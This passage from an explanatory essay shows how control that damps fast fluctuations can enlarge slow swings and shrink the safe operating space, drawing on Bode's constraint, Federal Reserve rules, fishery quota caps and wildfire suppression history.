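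Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a more direct proof. They write |*S*(ω)|² as a ratio of factors of the form 1 − 2*a* cos ω + *a*². The numerator has one factor for each way the uncontrolled system responds to a shock, and the denominator has one for each response of the controlled system. (If a response oscillates, the cosine is shifted, but the integral is unchanged.) The logarithm of each factor integrates to zero if |*a*| ≤ 1. For the lake, the denominator has a single factor, with *a* = 0.6.

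A factor with *a* above 1 means that the system's deviations would grow without control, and it makes the integral positive. One of their examples is a magnet that holds an object in the air. Without control, one part of the object's motion would grow by 22% at every time step. Any feedback that keeps the object up must therefore amplify disturbances by 22% on a geometric average over all frequencies. The controller in the example reduces slow disturbances and, as a result, amplifies fast ones.

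Bode's constraint is especially severe for people who suppress fast swings, because slow swings take up little of the frequency range. Brock and Durlauf use this reasoning to derive a lower bound on the damage. Suppose the manager halves the power of every swing shorter than five years. These swings cover 60% of the range, so power in the remaining 40% must rise, on a geometric average, by a factor of 2 to the power 60/40, or about 2.8. If she halves the power of every swing shorter than twenty years, only 10% of the range is left, and the factor is 2⁹, or 512. Halving the power of all swings longer than five years would raise the power of the faster ones by a factor of only about 1.6.

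### When control makes a system calmer

The total variance of a signal is the ordinary average of its spectrum, and the variance of the forecast error is the geometric average. An ordinary average is never smaller than a geometric one, and the two are equal only if the spectrum is flat. The first lake's shocks were independent, so its spectrum was flat and its total variance was already the lowest that feedback could achieve. Any rule that reacted to past levels would have raised it.

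Feedback can help when a system has some carry-over of its own, as most do. Imagine a second lake that drains slowly, so that 90% of each year's deviation remains the next year. With yearly shocks of variance 1, its level has a total variance of 5.26. If the manager uses the sluice to remove all the carry-over, only the new shock is left each year, and the variance drops to 1. The lake would then be below a threshold 3 units under its normal level in about one year in 740, compared with about one year in ten before.

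| Length of swing | First lake: power after adding 60% carry-over (before = 1) | Second lake: power after removing 90% carry-over (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.39 | 3.61 |
| 4 years | 0.74 | 1.81 |
| 5 years | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| 8 years | 1.96 | 0.54 |
| 20 years | 4.57 | 0.10 |
| Slowest | 6.25 | 0.01 |

Both columns satisfy Bode's constraint. In the second lake, control nearly eliminates the slow swings, which had a great deal of power, and enlarges swings shorter than about six years, which had little. Stabilisation can therefore be worthwhile despite the constraint, but a manager can be penalised for doing the right thing. The variance of the yearly change in the second lake rises from 1.05 to 2, so the second manager's results look almost twice as bad on the dashboard used to reward the first.

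Brock and Durlauf prove that the rule with the lowest total variance always turns the signal into white noise, as in the second lake, because a manager should already have offset whatever she could have predicted from the past. Many economic series resemble the second lake, with most of their power in slow swings, which is a reason to concentrate on those swings. But Brock and Durlauf warn that if the series also has a strong fast cycle, such as the yearly rise in activity at Christmas, this may amplify that cycle.

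### Three chairmen of the Federal Reserve

*Design Limits and Dynamic Policy Analysis* (Brock, Durlauf and Rondina, 2008) looked for such trade-offs in American monetary policy. It used interest-rate rules that earlier researchers had estimated for the Federal Reserve under Arthur Burns (in the 1970s), Paul Volcker (1979–1987) and Alan Greenspan (1987–1997). Each rule sets the interest rate based on recent inflation and the *output gap*, the difference between what the economy produces and its normal capacity. For comparison, the paper used the original Taylor rule, a standard formula that raises the rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and half a point for each point of output gap.

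All four rules were run in two small models of the economy. In the first, inflation and output depend only on the past and on the interest rate. In the second, they also depend on what people expect. Within each model, the shocks are the same for every rule, so differences in the results come from the rules. The table shows the variance due to slow swings, those lasting eight years or more.

| Rule | Inflation, no expectations | Output, no expectations | Inflation, with expectations | Output, with expectations |
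|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 11.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Burns | no stable result | no stable result | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Volcker | 8.4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Greenspan | 10.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In the model without expectations, the total variance of output was slightly lower under Volcker's rule than under Taylor's, at 5.4 against 5.6. Volcker's rule lowered the variance of medium swings, those lasting two to eight years, from 2.2 to 1.6, but raised that of slow swings from 3.0 to 3.5. The shift was larger in the model with expectations, where the variance of medium swings fell from 4.8 to 3.4 and that of slow swings rose from 4.1 to 7.2, six times the figure for Burns's rule. In exchange, Volcker's rule had the smallest slow swings in inflation in both models.

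The coefficients of Volcker's rule may explain why. The rule raises the interest rate by 2.4 points for each point of last quarter's output gap and lowers it by 2.04 points for each point of the gap in the quarter before that. It therefore responds strongly to a gap that has just opened, but a gap that persists raises the rate by only 0.36 points for each point of the gap, compared with 0.98 under Greenspan's rule. Like the manager of the first lake, Volcker's rule responds mainly to changes and only weakly to long deviations.

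Brock and colleagues compared each rule with the best available combinations of inflation variance and output variance. They judged the slow output swings under Volcker's rule to be an inefficient trade-off if expected inflation has little effect on current inflation, and an efficient one if it has a large effect. Expectations matter even more for Burns's rule, which raises the interest rate by only 0.85 points for each point of inflation. Without expectations, the model economy never stabilizes under this rule, but with them the rule gives the smallest slow output swings of the four.

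They also tested versions of the rules in which the interest rate depends partly on its own recent values, which makes it move more smoothly. Without expectations, this smoothing made Volcker's trade-off much worse. Slow inflation variance was only 0.5 lower than under Taylor's rule, and slow output variance was 1.6 higher.

These figures describe how rules behave in models, not what happened under the three chairmen. The two models give such different results for Burns that they can't show which chairman did best. But in both models, and with either version of the rule, Volcker's rule produced larger slow swings in output than Taylor's.

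### Results from many models

Two small models are a narrow basis for advice to central banks. In *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, Dück and Verona (2023) used nine models of the euro area and 29 of the United States to search for the interest-rate rules that best stabilise inflation and output growth, first counting all swings and then only those of particular lengths.

They illustrate the trade-off with one euro-area model. Compared with the rule that minimises the total variance of inflation, a rule aimed only at swings of two to eight years reduced those swings by just 2% and faster ones by 10%, but increased slow ones by 60% and the total variance by 11%. A rule aimed at the slow swings reduced them by 19% and increased the fast ones by 40%. The two-to-eight-year rule is a poor trade-off by almost any standard, though another model might give quite different figures.

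Across the whole set of models, Dück and Verona recommend a restrained response to inflation. When the central bank aimed to stabilise all inflation swings, the best rules for individual American models immediately raised the interest rate by an average of 2.2 points for each point of inflation. When it targeted only medium swings, or only slow ones, the average was 1.8. A single rule that had to work reasonably well in all 29 models responded by only 0.9 and 0.7 of a point respectively. Uncertainty about the right model was therefore a much stronger reason for caution than the choice of swings to stabilise. If the bank targeted medium and slow swings together, the best response was almost as strong as for total variance. In *Beyond one-size-fits-all*, Dück and Verona (2025) again report that robust rules are much less aggressive. They add that ignoring model uncertainty is harmful, while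 guarding against it does relatively little harm.

Actual economies also show signs of such a shift. American output fluctuated less than before from the mid-1980s until the financial crisis of 2007–08, a period economists call the *Great Moderation*. Crowley and Hughes Hallett (2014), in *Volatility transfers between cycles*, find that volatility moved from fast cycles to slow ones during these years, and they call the moderation "more mirage than moderation". In their model, a central bank that became more averse to inflation, or less committed to stabilising output, could have caused the transfer. Lucke (2025), in *The great moderation and the financial cycle*, also finds a shift towards medium-term swings but links it to cycles in the financial sector, which in his account dampen short-term fluctuations in output and amplify longer ones.

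Both findings fit the waterbed effect, but neither proves that policy was responsible. Bode's constraint applies to two rules facing the same shocks, and the shocks may have changed in the 1980s. If fast shocks became weaker for reasons unrelated to policy, slow swings would make up a larger share of the variance without having grown. Crowley and Hughes Hallett report that the slow cycles also grew in absolute terms, which weaker fast shocks alone would not explain, but slow shocks could have become stronger.

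### Where the constraint loosens

Brock and colleagues show that with two variables, Bode's constraint applies to the product of the two spectra minus a term for how closely the variables move together, rather than to each spectrum separately. If inflation and output each have a power of 1 at some frequency and their correlation there is 0.8, the constrained quantity is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If a rule removed the correlation, both powers could fall to 0.6 and the quantity would still be 0.36, so the constraint would not require an increase at any other frequency. Whether any rule can do this depends on the economy.

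With two variables, a rule's effect can also depend on how a disturbance is divided between inflation and output, a risk that doesn't arise with only one variable. In the model without expectations, the smoother version of Greenspan's rule could almost eliminate a slow disturbance or make it nearly five times as large as under Taylor's rule, depending on that division.

Expectations can relax the constraint further. Households and firms may see a shock before the central bank can respond to it. If they know how the bank will react, they adjust their behaviour at once, so the bank's rule changes the effect of the current shock. Brock and colleagues prove that the integral can then be negative, and in their model with expectations it was negative for both Volcker's and Greenspan's estimated rules. Compared with Taylor's rule, Greenspan's roughly halved the medium and slow swings in output,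 and inflation was hardly more variable.

The formula also assumes a linear system, in which a shock twice as large has twice the effect. Systems with thresholds are not linear, although models of lakes and fisheries with thresholds can show the same shift from fast swings to slow ones. Some theorists have extended the idea by replacing the spectrum with measures of information. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) generalises Bode's formula to nonlinear systems and recovers the original when the system is linear and the noise is normally distributed. *Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) shows that feedback never lowers a disturbance's *entropy rate*, the new uncertainty it brings in each period. These results limit how predictable control can make a signal, but unlike the spectrum of a linear system, they do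 not identify which swings will grow.

The constraint also doesn't apply to a manager who can predict the shock. Suppose a winter snow survey lets the manager of the first lake predict half of the variance in the next summer's level. If she adjusts her releases in advance to offset the predicted part, she halves the power of the swings at every frequency, so the variance of the level and the variance of its year-to-year changes both fall by half.

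## How steady harvests and steady inputs can bring a collapse closer

Larger slow swings do limited harm in a system that always returns to normal, but they are dangerous in one with a threshold. A steady harvest can create a threshold where there was none.

In an invented fishery, a stock of *N* fish grows each year by 0.5*N*(1 − *N*/1,000), a pattern called *logistic growth*. A small stock grows by almost 50% a year, and growth stops at 1,000 fish, the most the water can support. Growth is fastest at a stock of 500, which adds 125 fish a year.

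Suppose the authority fixes the catch at 120 a year. The stock holds steady at 400 and at 600, where growth equals the catch. Between these levels the fish add more than 120 a year, so the stock climbs to 600. Above 600 they add less, so it falls back. Below the threshold of 400 they also add less than 120, but each loss reduces the next year's growth, so the stock keeps shrinking until it is gone.

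If the fleet instead takes 20% of the stock each year, the stock again settles at 600 and the catch at 120. But the catch now falls when the stock does, and the stock recovers from any level above zero. It also recovers faster from small shocks. Near 600, a shortfall of 10 fish raises the yearly growth by 1, which gives a rate of return of 0.1. Under the 20% rule, the same shortfall also lowers the catch by 2, so the rate is 0.3.

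The stock's variance depends on this rate just as the variance of the ball in the valley does. If random shocks have a strength of 20, the stock typically strays about 45 from its normal level under the fixed catch and about 26 under the 20% rule. Under the 20% rule, the catch varies by about 5 a year, or 4%. The fixed catch removes that small variation but triples the variance of the stock.

If a disease cuts the stock from 600 to 350 and the authority keeps the quota at 120, the stock falls to about 200 after ten years. The fleet still lands its full quota for thirteen years, so a record of landings would not show the decline until the fourteenth, when there are too few fish left to fill the quota. Under the 20% rule, the catch would drop to 70 in the first year and return to about 100 by the fifth, when the stock would have passed 500. The fleet would land about 170 fewer fish over those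 five years, but the fishery would survive.

*Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* compares the same two policies in simulations of North Sea cod. Taking a constant share gave a wider margin of safety and a clearer boundary between safe and unsafe levels of fishing than taking a constant catch, which had no distinct range of low risk. But neither policy met its targets for the whole simulation when the climate and the model's parameters were uncertain, and the risk rose within a few years even at low levels of fishing.

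### Shocks that come in runs

A manager can also bring a collapse closer without touching the average catch, by making the shocks slower. Let *x* be the stock's deviation from 600 under the fixed catch, and suppose a fraction φ of it remains after a year. Let the yearly shocks have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ with the previous year's shock, which fades in the usual way (ρ², ρ³ and so on) over longer gaps. Then the variance of *x* is

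(1 + φρ) / [(1 − φ²)(1 − φρ)].

Here φ is 0.9. With independent shocks, ρ is zero and the stock's variance is 5.3. Raising ρ to 0.6 increases that variance to 17.6, although each year's shock is no larger than before, because bad years now tend to follow bad years, before the stock has recovered. Yet the variance of the year-to-year change in the shocks falls from 2 to 0.8.

Smoothing can also make the shocks larger overall, as the 60% sluice-gate rule did with the swings in its lake's level. If shocks with the same pattern hit the fish stock, the stock's variance would be about 27. In this example, the slowness of the shocks multiplies the variance by 3.3, and their greater size multiplies it by another 1.6.

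### Three models with thresholds

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) looks for this effect in established models of a lake, a fish population and a cattle range. In each model, a manager uses a weighted average of past years to reduce short-term variance (variance over two to four years). The setting *u* controls the correction, and the manager does not intervene when *u* = 0.

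The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Phosphorus from sources such as sewage feeds algae, and some of it builds up in the mud on the lake bed. The water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams per square metre enters the lake each year, so this range is the safe operating space. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the mud and the water, and above 1.84 grams the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. The manager runs a sewage plant and releases slightly more or less phosphorus to counter the effects of recent shocks.

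With *u* set to −0.6, the variance of phosphorus in the water fell for swings shorter than about six years and rose for longer ones. The lake left its clear state at a lower average load and spent less time in that state over a run of 5,000 steps. The manager did not change the limits of 1.47 and 1.84 grams, which come from the model without random shocks. The lake left at a lower load because the slow swings, now larger, pushed it past the limit from further away.

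In the fish model, the fleet takes a fixed share of the stock, as under the 20% rule above. But the growth curve is more complicated than the logistic one, and at moderate harvest rates the stock has two stable levels, one high and one low, with a threshold between them. As the harvest rate rises, the high level and the threshold move closer until they meet, and the stock then drops to the low level. The safe operating space is the range of harvest rates at which the high level still exists.

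Carpenter and colleagues ran two versions of this model. In the first, the manager measures the environmental shocks and smooths them directly. With *u* at 0.8, the harvest varied less over the short term and more over the long term, and the stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate. They also tried independent shocks, which made the harvest vary more from year to year. In the second, the manager watches the catch and adjusts it to keep it steady. With *u* at −0.6, the slow swings grew and the stock again collapsed at a lower harvest rate.

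The cattle range can turn from grassland into woodland if heavy grazing coincides with drought. Raising the number of cattle in the model from 10 to 50 brings the stable mixture of grass and wood closer to the threshold. The manager steadies the amount of grass by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants. Without this control, the average amount of grass declined smoothly as cattle were added and levelled off at about 500. When the manager reduced short-term variance, the grass collapsed at a lower number of cattle and only woody plants remained. When she reduced the slow swings instead and accepted larger fast ones, grass stayed abundant at every number of cattle tested.

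The models are therefore not evidence against control in general. This manager, like the manager of the slowly draining lake, made her system safer by flattening its spectrum.

### Slower shocks or heavier fishing

The lake model and the fish model with smoothed shocks isolate the effect of slower noise, because the manager changes only the timing of the shocks and leaves the load or harvest rate alone. The fish model with a steadied catch does not isolate this effect, because the manager's adjustments also raised the average harvest slightly, as Carpenter and colleagues point out.

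A slight rise in the catch can matter a great deal near the limit. In the logistic fishery, raising the fixed catch by 3%, from 120 to 124, lowers the stable stock from 600 to 545 and raises the threshold from 400 to 455, which removes more than half the distance between them. One would have to rerun the steadied catch with its average held at the original level to find out how much of the earlier collapse came from slow swings. The rangeland has a similar complication because the manager steadies the grass by acting on the plants that compete with it.

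The cleanest evidence therefore comes from a kind of control that few managers have. A sewage plant operator can time discharges, but nobody can smooth the weather over a fishing ground, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that direct control of the noise may be impossible in many ecosystems. Managers can more realistically adjust the catch, but then the two causes are mixed.

### The paper's six consequences

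Carpenter and colleagues list six consequences of controlling variance and use models to demonstrate two of them: variance shifts from fast swings to slow ones, and the safe operating space shrinks. When the manager smooths only the shocks, these are the same effect. The ecosystem's thresholds don't change, but the slow swings become larger and can cross them from conditions that used to be safe.

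According to the paper's summary table, reducing fast variance "guarantees" an increase in slow variance. Bode's constraint implies this for many linear systems, but according to the main text, no equally complete theory exists for ecosystems like these. For them, the increase was found in simulations.

The other four consequences rest on earlier literature, and the simulations do not test them:

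- Managers lose the chance to learn how the system behaves under different conditions. The support comes from work on *adaptive management*, which treats management as a series of experiments and needs contrasting states to compare.
- Rising variance can warn of an approaching threshold, and controlling the variance can mask that warning.
- People and institutions that experience little disturbance become locked into one way of working. Farmers in Australia's Goulburn–Broken catchment concentrated on valuable irrigated crops and coped well with the market and climate swings that affect those crops. Meanwhile salt built up in the groundwater and brought the whole region close to a threshold. The Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal became similarly well adapted to familiar fluctuations and vulnerable to long-term changes in climate and in the way people managed the water.
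- Organisms and communities that experience no moderate stress may lose their capacity to withstand it.

The irrigation cases show that a system can handle familiar disturbances well and still be fragile. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reducing variance, because irrigation also changed the crops and the water table.

### How far the models can carry the claim

All three models were built to represent systems with alternative stable states, so they can be used to show that smoothing can cause a collapse, but not how often it would. A fishery without a threshold might have larger slow swings under the same control and never collapse. Carpenter and colleagues describe their evidence as a "limited family" of models combined with other literature, and call for work on more complex ecosystems.

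How risky a policy looks also depends on the period over which collapses are counted. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, in *How Does Knowledge Infrastructure Mobilization Influence the Safe Operating Space*, note that a fishery exposed to random shocks of unlimited size is certain to fail eventually, so a safe operating space can be defined only for a chosen time horizon. Each step in Carpenter and colleagues' models is a year, so the lake results are averages over 5,000 years and each point in the fish results comes from 100,000 years. A policy that looks much worse on that scale may add only a small risk over the thirty years that a fishing community plans for.

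Carpenter and colleagues accept that smoothing makes short-term output larger and more predictable, so whether to smooth depends on how much weight people give to the near future. They think managers and the public may reject a policy that makes ecosystems more resilient if it also makes yields less reliable.

In an article from the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Carpenter compares managed ecosystems to a river between levees, which stays within its banks for years and then floods more destructively. The comparison shows how control can replace frequent small losses with rare large ones, but a levee blocks high water up to a certain height, whereas the controls in the models make swings slower.

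Later modelling has extended the argument to people who gather food in the wild. *Should I stay or should I go?* reports a trade-off between reducing variance and keeping a large safe operating space when foragers move back and forth between two habitats. This is another model with the same kind of result, and field data would be stronger evidence. The closest thing to field evidence comes from fisheries, where scientists have tested actual harvest rules on models fitted to particular stocks.

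### Rules that cap the yearly change in a quota

Few authorities fix a catch permanently, but many limit how much the quota can change each year. Scientists calculate the catch that would produce the desired fishing pressure. If that catch is within, say, 10% of last year's quota, it becomes the new quota. Otherwise, the quota moves 10% toward the calculated catch.

Suppose the authority in the logistic fishery aims to take 20% of the stock, and a shock hits when the stock is 600 and the quota is 120. Such a cap then limits how fast the quota may fall. The table shows the results, simulated in yearly steps.

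| Largest yearly change in the quota | Years for the quota to halve | Smallest stock that recovers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | any above zero |
| 30% | 2 | about 110 |
| 20% | 4 | about 150 |
| 10% | 7 | about 215 |
| No change allowed | never | just above 400 |

The cap creates a threshold that the 20% rule alone doesn't have, because the fleet keeps taking too many fish while the quota catches up with the stock. A tighter cap raises the threshold.

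Before Carpenter and colleagues wrote their paper, Kell, Pastoors and colleagues (2005) tested caps of 10% to 40% for the European Commission. *Evaluation of multiple management objectives for Northeast Atlantic flatfish stocks* describes their simulations of seven stocks of plaice and sole. The simulated managers, like real ones, had to estimate the stock from imperfect data. Caps of 20% to 40% had little effect on the size or stability of the yield, but a cap of 10% could keep managers from meeting their targets and cause slow cycles in the stock.

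These results are evidence against any general claim that limiting yearly changes is harmful, but they also cast doubt on the need for caps. Contrary to expert opinion, aiming for constant fishing pressure could give fairly stable yields even though the number of young fish varied. Management itself caused part of the fluctuation, because scientists set next year's quota before they have this year's complete catch figures, so the quota reflects an earlier state of the stock.

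*An evaluation of multi-annual management strategies for ICES roundfish stocks* (Kell, Pilling and colleagues, 2006) applied the same method to eight stocks of cod, haddock, saithe, whiting and hake. It ran 100 simulations of each policy, each covering 30 years. Caps of 10% and 20% generally affected managers' ability to reach their targets, and in the longer term tighter caps produced larger and slower swings in yield and spawning stock. For North Sea haddock, which occasionally produce a very large generation of young, a cap made managers slower to respond.

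The effect of a cap depended so heavily on the stock's biology, its current size and the way scientists assessed it that nobody could have predicted it beforehand. A cap mattered less when the stock was already near the level that the target fishing pressure would produce. It was most dangerous for small or declining stocks, because limiting cuts to the catch could make them collapse. Kell and colleagues therefore advise changing catches faster when a stock is low or falling than when it is high or growing.

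The rule for cod in the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, already includes such a safeguard. When the spawning stock is at least 460,000 tonnes, the rule keeps the target fishing pressure constant and caps quota changes at 20%, previously 10%. Below that level, it reduces the pressure in proportion to the stock and suspends the cap. In the logistic fishery, suspending the cap at low stocks would remove the threshold.

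Goto, Filin and colleagues (2021) found in *Tradeoffs of managing cod as a sustainable resource in fluctuating environments* that the safeguard may not be enough. They simulated the stock to 2090 with no cap and with eight caps from 50% down to 5%, 25 times each. Their model includes sea temperature, capelin (a small fish that is the cod's main prey) and cannibalism, since adult cod eat more young cod when capelin are scarce. They measured the risk that the spawning stock would be below 220,000 tonnes, a level at which reproduction is likely to suffer, during the last twenty simulated years. Fisheries managers consider a risk above 5% unacceptable. The risk was below 2% with caps of 30% or looser, but as high as 6.5% with tighter ones.

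When the stock is growing, the cap holds the quota down, so adult cod become very numerous and eat more of the young. The stock then starts to shrink, but fishing pressure keeps rising because the quota is still catching up with the earlier growth. Once the spawning stock falls below 460,000 tonnes, the rule suspends the cap and fishing drops sharply. Fishing pressure and the stock peak four to five years apart. A 10% cap applied in about 70% of the years.

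With the caps, the stock came closer to failure because it swung more widely around its average, even though the average adult stock was larger than without a cap. The average catch was also 10% to 22% higher, so averages alone would have made the caps look like a success.

Goto and colleagues present their findings as support for Carpenter and colleagues, but the two patterns match only partly. Long-term swings in the catch did increase. In the lake model, however, variance moved from fast swings to slow ones, whereas the stock's main cycle stayed at about nine years and its swings grew larger. Only the cycle in young cod survival clearly lengthened, from about four years to about ten.

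The result also depends on whether the cod eat each other and whether their food supply varies. When Goto and colleagues removed cannibalism from the model, the catch changed by less than 2% a year and the 10% cap never applied. With cannibalism but a constant supply of capelin, the cap applied in only about 7% of the years. An official evaluation in 2016 had included cannibalism but assumed constant conditions, and found that the cap made catches less variable.

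The exact level of risk is less certain than the mechanism. Goto and colleagues checked that 25 runs were enough to give stable averages and standard deviations, but estimating rare events usually takes more, so the difference between 6.5% and the 5% limit could be partly chance. But they also assumed that scientists always know the size of the stock and that the fleet lands exactly its quota, so they expect the true risk to be higher.

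## What ecosystems lose when disturbance is suppressed

In the lake and fish models with smoothed shocks, the thresholds stayed where they were, and larger slow swings reached them. In Holling's African grassland, by contrast, bursts of grazing had kept the hardy grasses in place, so steadier grazing changed the land itself. Many small disturbances help maintain ecosystems in this way. A mild fire burns dead needles and saplings before they build up, and an insect outbreak opens gaps where other kinds of tree can grow. Preventing such disturbances makes the record calmer at once, but the forest gradually becomes more vulnerable in ways the record doesn't show.

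Suppose fire reaches a random tenth of a forest every year. Land that has burned in the past twenty years has little fuel, so it burns mildly. Elsewhere, fire kills the trees. A patch has a 12% chance of going twenty years without fire (0.9²⁰), so each year about 1.2% of the forest burns severely and 8.8% burns mildly. The forest authority then hires crews who put out 90% of the mild fires but cannot stop the severe ones.

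| Period | Forest burned in the year | Forest burned severely |
|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 10% | 1.2% |
| First year | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Twenty years later | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Long-run average | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The policy looks like a success throughout if the authority judges itself by total area burned. It does no harm to the trees in the first year either, although severe fires now make up 58% of the burned area instead of 12%. The harm comes later, as land that mild fires would have cleared passes the twenty-year mark. Severe fires eventually burn about two and a half times as much forest as they did before the crews arrived.

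### Putting out the mild fires

American fire policy has followed a similar course. In 1910, exceptional winds drove a fire across 1.2 million hectares of Idaho and Montana in two days. The United States then adopted a policy of aggressive suppression, as *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* (2014) recounts. According to Colorado Politics' *Firefighters’ deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy* (2026), the Forest Service's "10 a.m. policy" of 1935 required crews to put out any new fire by the morning after someone reported it. The agency kept this rule until 1978. Success was easy to measure because it depended only on whether a fire was out by the deadline.

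Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*, separate two effects of such a policy, both of which appear in the invented forest. The *suppression paradox* is delayed, because putting out a fire today leaves fuel that makes later fires harder to put out. The *suppression bias* is immediate. Crews can extinguish weak fires much more easily than intense ones, so the fires that remain are mostly intense.

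Kreider and colleagues measured the bias with a simulation. For each of 1,000 ignitions, they drew a random day in a 150-day fire season and a run of weather, then simulated the same fire under five policies. Under three of them, crews arrived after one, two or four hours and were more likely to succeed if the fire was still small and weak. Under the fourth, called *progressive suppression*, crews made no initial attack and later concentrated on the more intense parts of the fire. Under the fifth, nobody intervened. They ran one series at 25 levels of dryness and another at 25 levels of fuel, repeating each level forty times, for a total of five million fires per series.

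Because the weather, slope and fuel were the same under every policy, only suppression can explain the differences. Compared with no suppression, the fastest response more than doubled the share of each fire that burned severely. It also raised average severity by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of drying would under a high-emissions climate scenario. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the area burned, compared with 4% without suppression. Progressive suppression instead reduced the share that burned severely by about 16%.

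The simulation estimates the size of the bias, but the direction follows from the assumption that crews do better against weak fires. The bias applies to the average burned hectare, not the total damage. Crews in the model can only shorten the distance a fire travels, so they cannot increase the number of hectares that burn severely. Kreider and colleagues acknowledge that suppression reduces the total area burned.

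Kreider and colleagues put more weight on how fast the area burned grows. As the simulated climate dried, it grew by 5.0% a year with the fastest response and by 1.8% without suppression. But faster growth from a low base can still leave less fire. If a forest with suppression starts at 5,000 hectares burned a year and one without it starts at 100,000, they reach about 57,000 and 244,000 hectares after fifty years. People near the first forest would have seen burning increase elevenfold. The researchers argue that this matters because societies adapt to the amount of fire they are used to.

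This simulation includes the bias but leaves out the paradox, because each fire starts on land that earlier fires have not affected. Both are needed to show that suppression eventually causes more severe burning than it prevents. Kreider and colleagues therefore consider their estimates conservative. They also point out that the simulated pattern resembles the American record, in which the largest 1% of fires account for 98% of the area burned. The resemblance supports their account of how suppression works, but the simulated results without suppression are hard to check because almost no forest is free of it.

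### Four centuries of fire scars

Researchers can compare today's forests with the same forests before suppression. A tree that survives a ground fire often carries a scar that can be dated from its rings. In *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, Parks, Guiterman and colleagues used scars from 1,851 sites in the United States and Canada to calculate the share of sites that burned in an average year before 1880. At that rate, the sites would have burned a total of 4,346 times between 1984 and 2022. Maps of modern fires showed that they burned 989 times, or 23% of that number. In 2020, a year of record fires, 6% of the sites burned, the same share as in an average year before 1880 and well below the 29% that burned in 1748.

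A warming climate cannot explain this deficit, because warmer and drier conditions favour fire. Parks and colleagues attribute it to suppression, but also to the end of traditional burning, much of it by Indigenous peoples, and to the clearing and breaking up of forests. Their method probably understates the deficit, because they counted a site as burned whenever it lay inside the boundary of a modern fire, whereas fire scars miss some historical fires.

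A fire deficit does not by itself mean that a forest has lost resilience. The best evidence of such a loss comes from a single landscape, the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026) used 1,240 scarred trees to describe its fire history in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*. From 1508 to 1899, fires that scarred at least a tenth of the sites typically came every three years, and never more than twelve years apart. After 1899, the next significant fire came in 1977. Since 1995, severe fires have removed the conifers from about 61,000 hectares, a quarter of the landscape.

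Much of that land seems to have passed the point where forest readily grows back. Most of these conifers have heavy seeds that seldom travel more than 100 metres from the parent tree, so few reach the middle of a large burn. Shrubs and grasses that resprout from their roots take over, and the land can remain without forest for decades or centuries. The old ground fires, which burned every few years, thinned the saplings but left the large trees alive, so the forest survived repeated burning.

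To test whether earlier centuries could have had fires as severe as today's, Wion and colleagues placed similar severe burns on a map in 606 random arrangements and counted how many fire-scar sites they hit. Every arrangement destroyed some of the sites, and the average loss was 38%. Because trees at these sites survived repeated fires, which left scars, they conclude that no thirty-year period since 1500 had comparable burning.

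The test is biased against detecting severe fire, because a place where fire killed every tree in 1650 would have no older scars to sample. But this bias cannot explain the whole result. If a quarter of the landscape had burned severely at random every thirty years, only about 2% would have escaped for four centuries, and long records would be very rare. The test could more easily miss an isolated severe episode. Old shrub patches provide a separate check, and the largest from before 1995 covers only 368 hectares.

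### Grazing, drought and the kind of forest

Fire in the Jemez Mountains began to decline before organised suppression. The last large fire of the old pattern burned in 1899, eleven years before the fires that led to the national suppression policy. Wion and colleagues explain that the railroad reached New Mexico in 1879 and brought millions of sheep and cattle, which ate the grass that had carried fire across the ground. The end of Indigenous burning removed another source of mild fires. Suppression then kept fire out for most of the twentieth century, while loggers took the large fire-resistant trees and dense stands of small ones grew up. A severe drought in this century dried out the forest. This history supports the claim that losing mild fire made the forest fragile, but it doesn't show how much of that loss fire crews caused.

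Fire suppression is also an imperfect test of smoothing because it reduces the average amount of fire as well as its fluctuation. A policy that kept the average but evened out the timing might be harmless. In dry pine forest, for example, a mild fire every three years is a fairly steady regime.

Comparing places can rule out some causes that comparing periods cannot. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* (2020) examined the forest around towns in northern Canada and found that, near about three quarters of the towns, at most 10% of the forest had burned in the previous thirty years. In all but one of the fire zones studied, the forest near towns had burned less than the zone as a whole. Regional climate cannot explain a difference within a zone. Fire suppression near towns is an obvious explanation, but people may also have built in places that were less likely to burn.

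The effect of losing fire depends on the forest, too. Lodgepole pine and high-elevation spruce and fir have always burned rarely and severely, so putting out fires there removes few mild ones. Parks and colleagues report that in parts of eastern North America, shade-loving trees have moved into oak and pine woods that no longer burn. Such woods lose their fire-adapted species, and the new trees make them damper and *less* flammable, although they can still burn in a severe drought.

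Suppression can also reduce fire as intended. In simulations of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) found that strong, active suppression cut the area burned by up to about 89%, and a less favourable climate hardly changed this figure. That is a large benefit for people who live there, although suppression should be expected to do best on this measure.

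The most useful counterevidence comes from places that have brought fire back. In the 1970s, managers of the Gila Wilderness in New Mexico, the Saguaro Wilderness in Arizona and parts of Yosemite National Park began letting some lightning fires burn and setting other fires deliberately. Parks and colleagues report that these areas now burn about as often as they used to and face less risk of severe fire. They have warmed along with the rest of the region, so a warmer climate does not by itself make mild fire impossible. But these are large protected areas that never lost fire completely, and what worked there may not work in a dense forest beside a suburb.

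### Full suppression in 2025 and 2026

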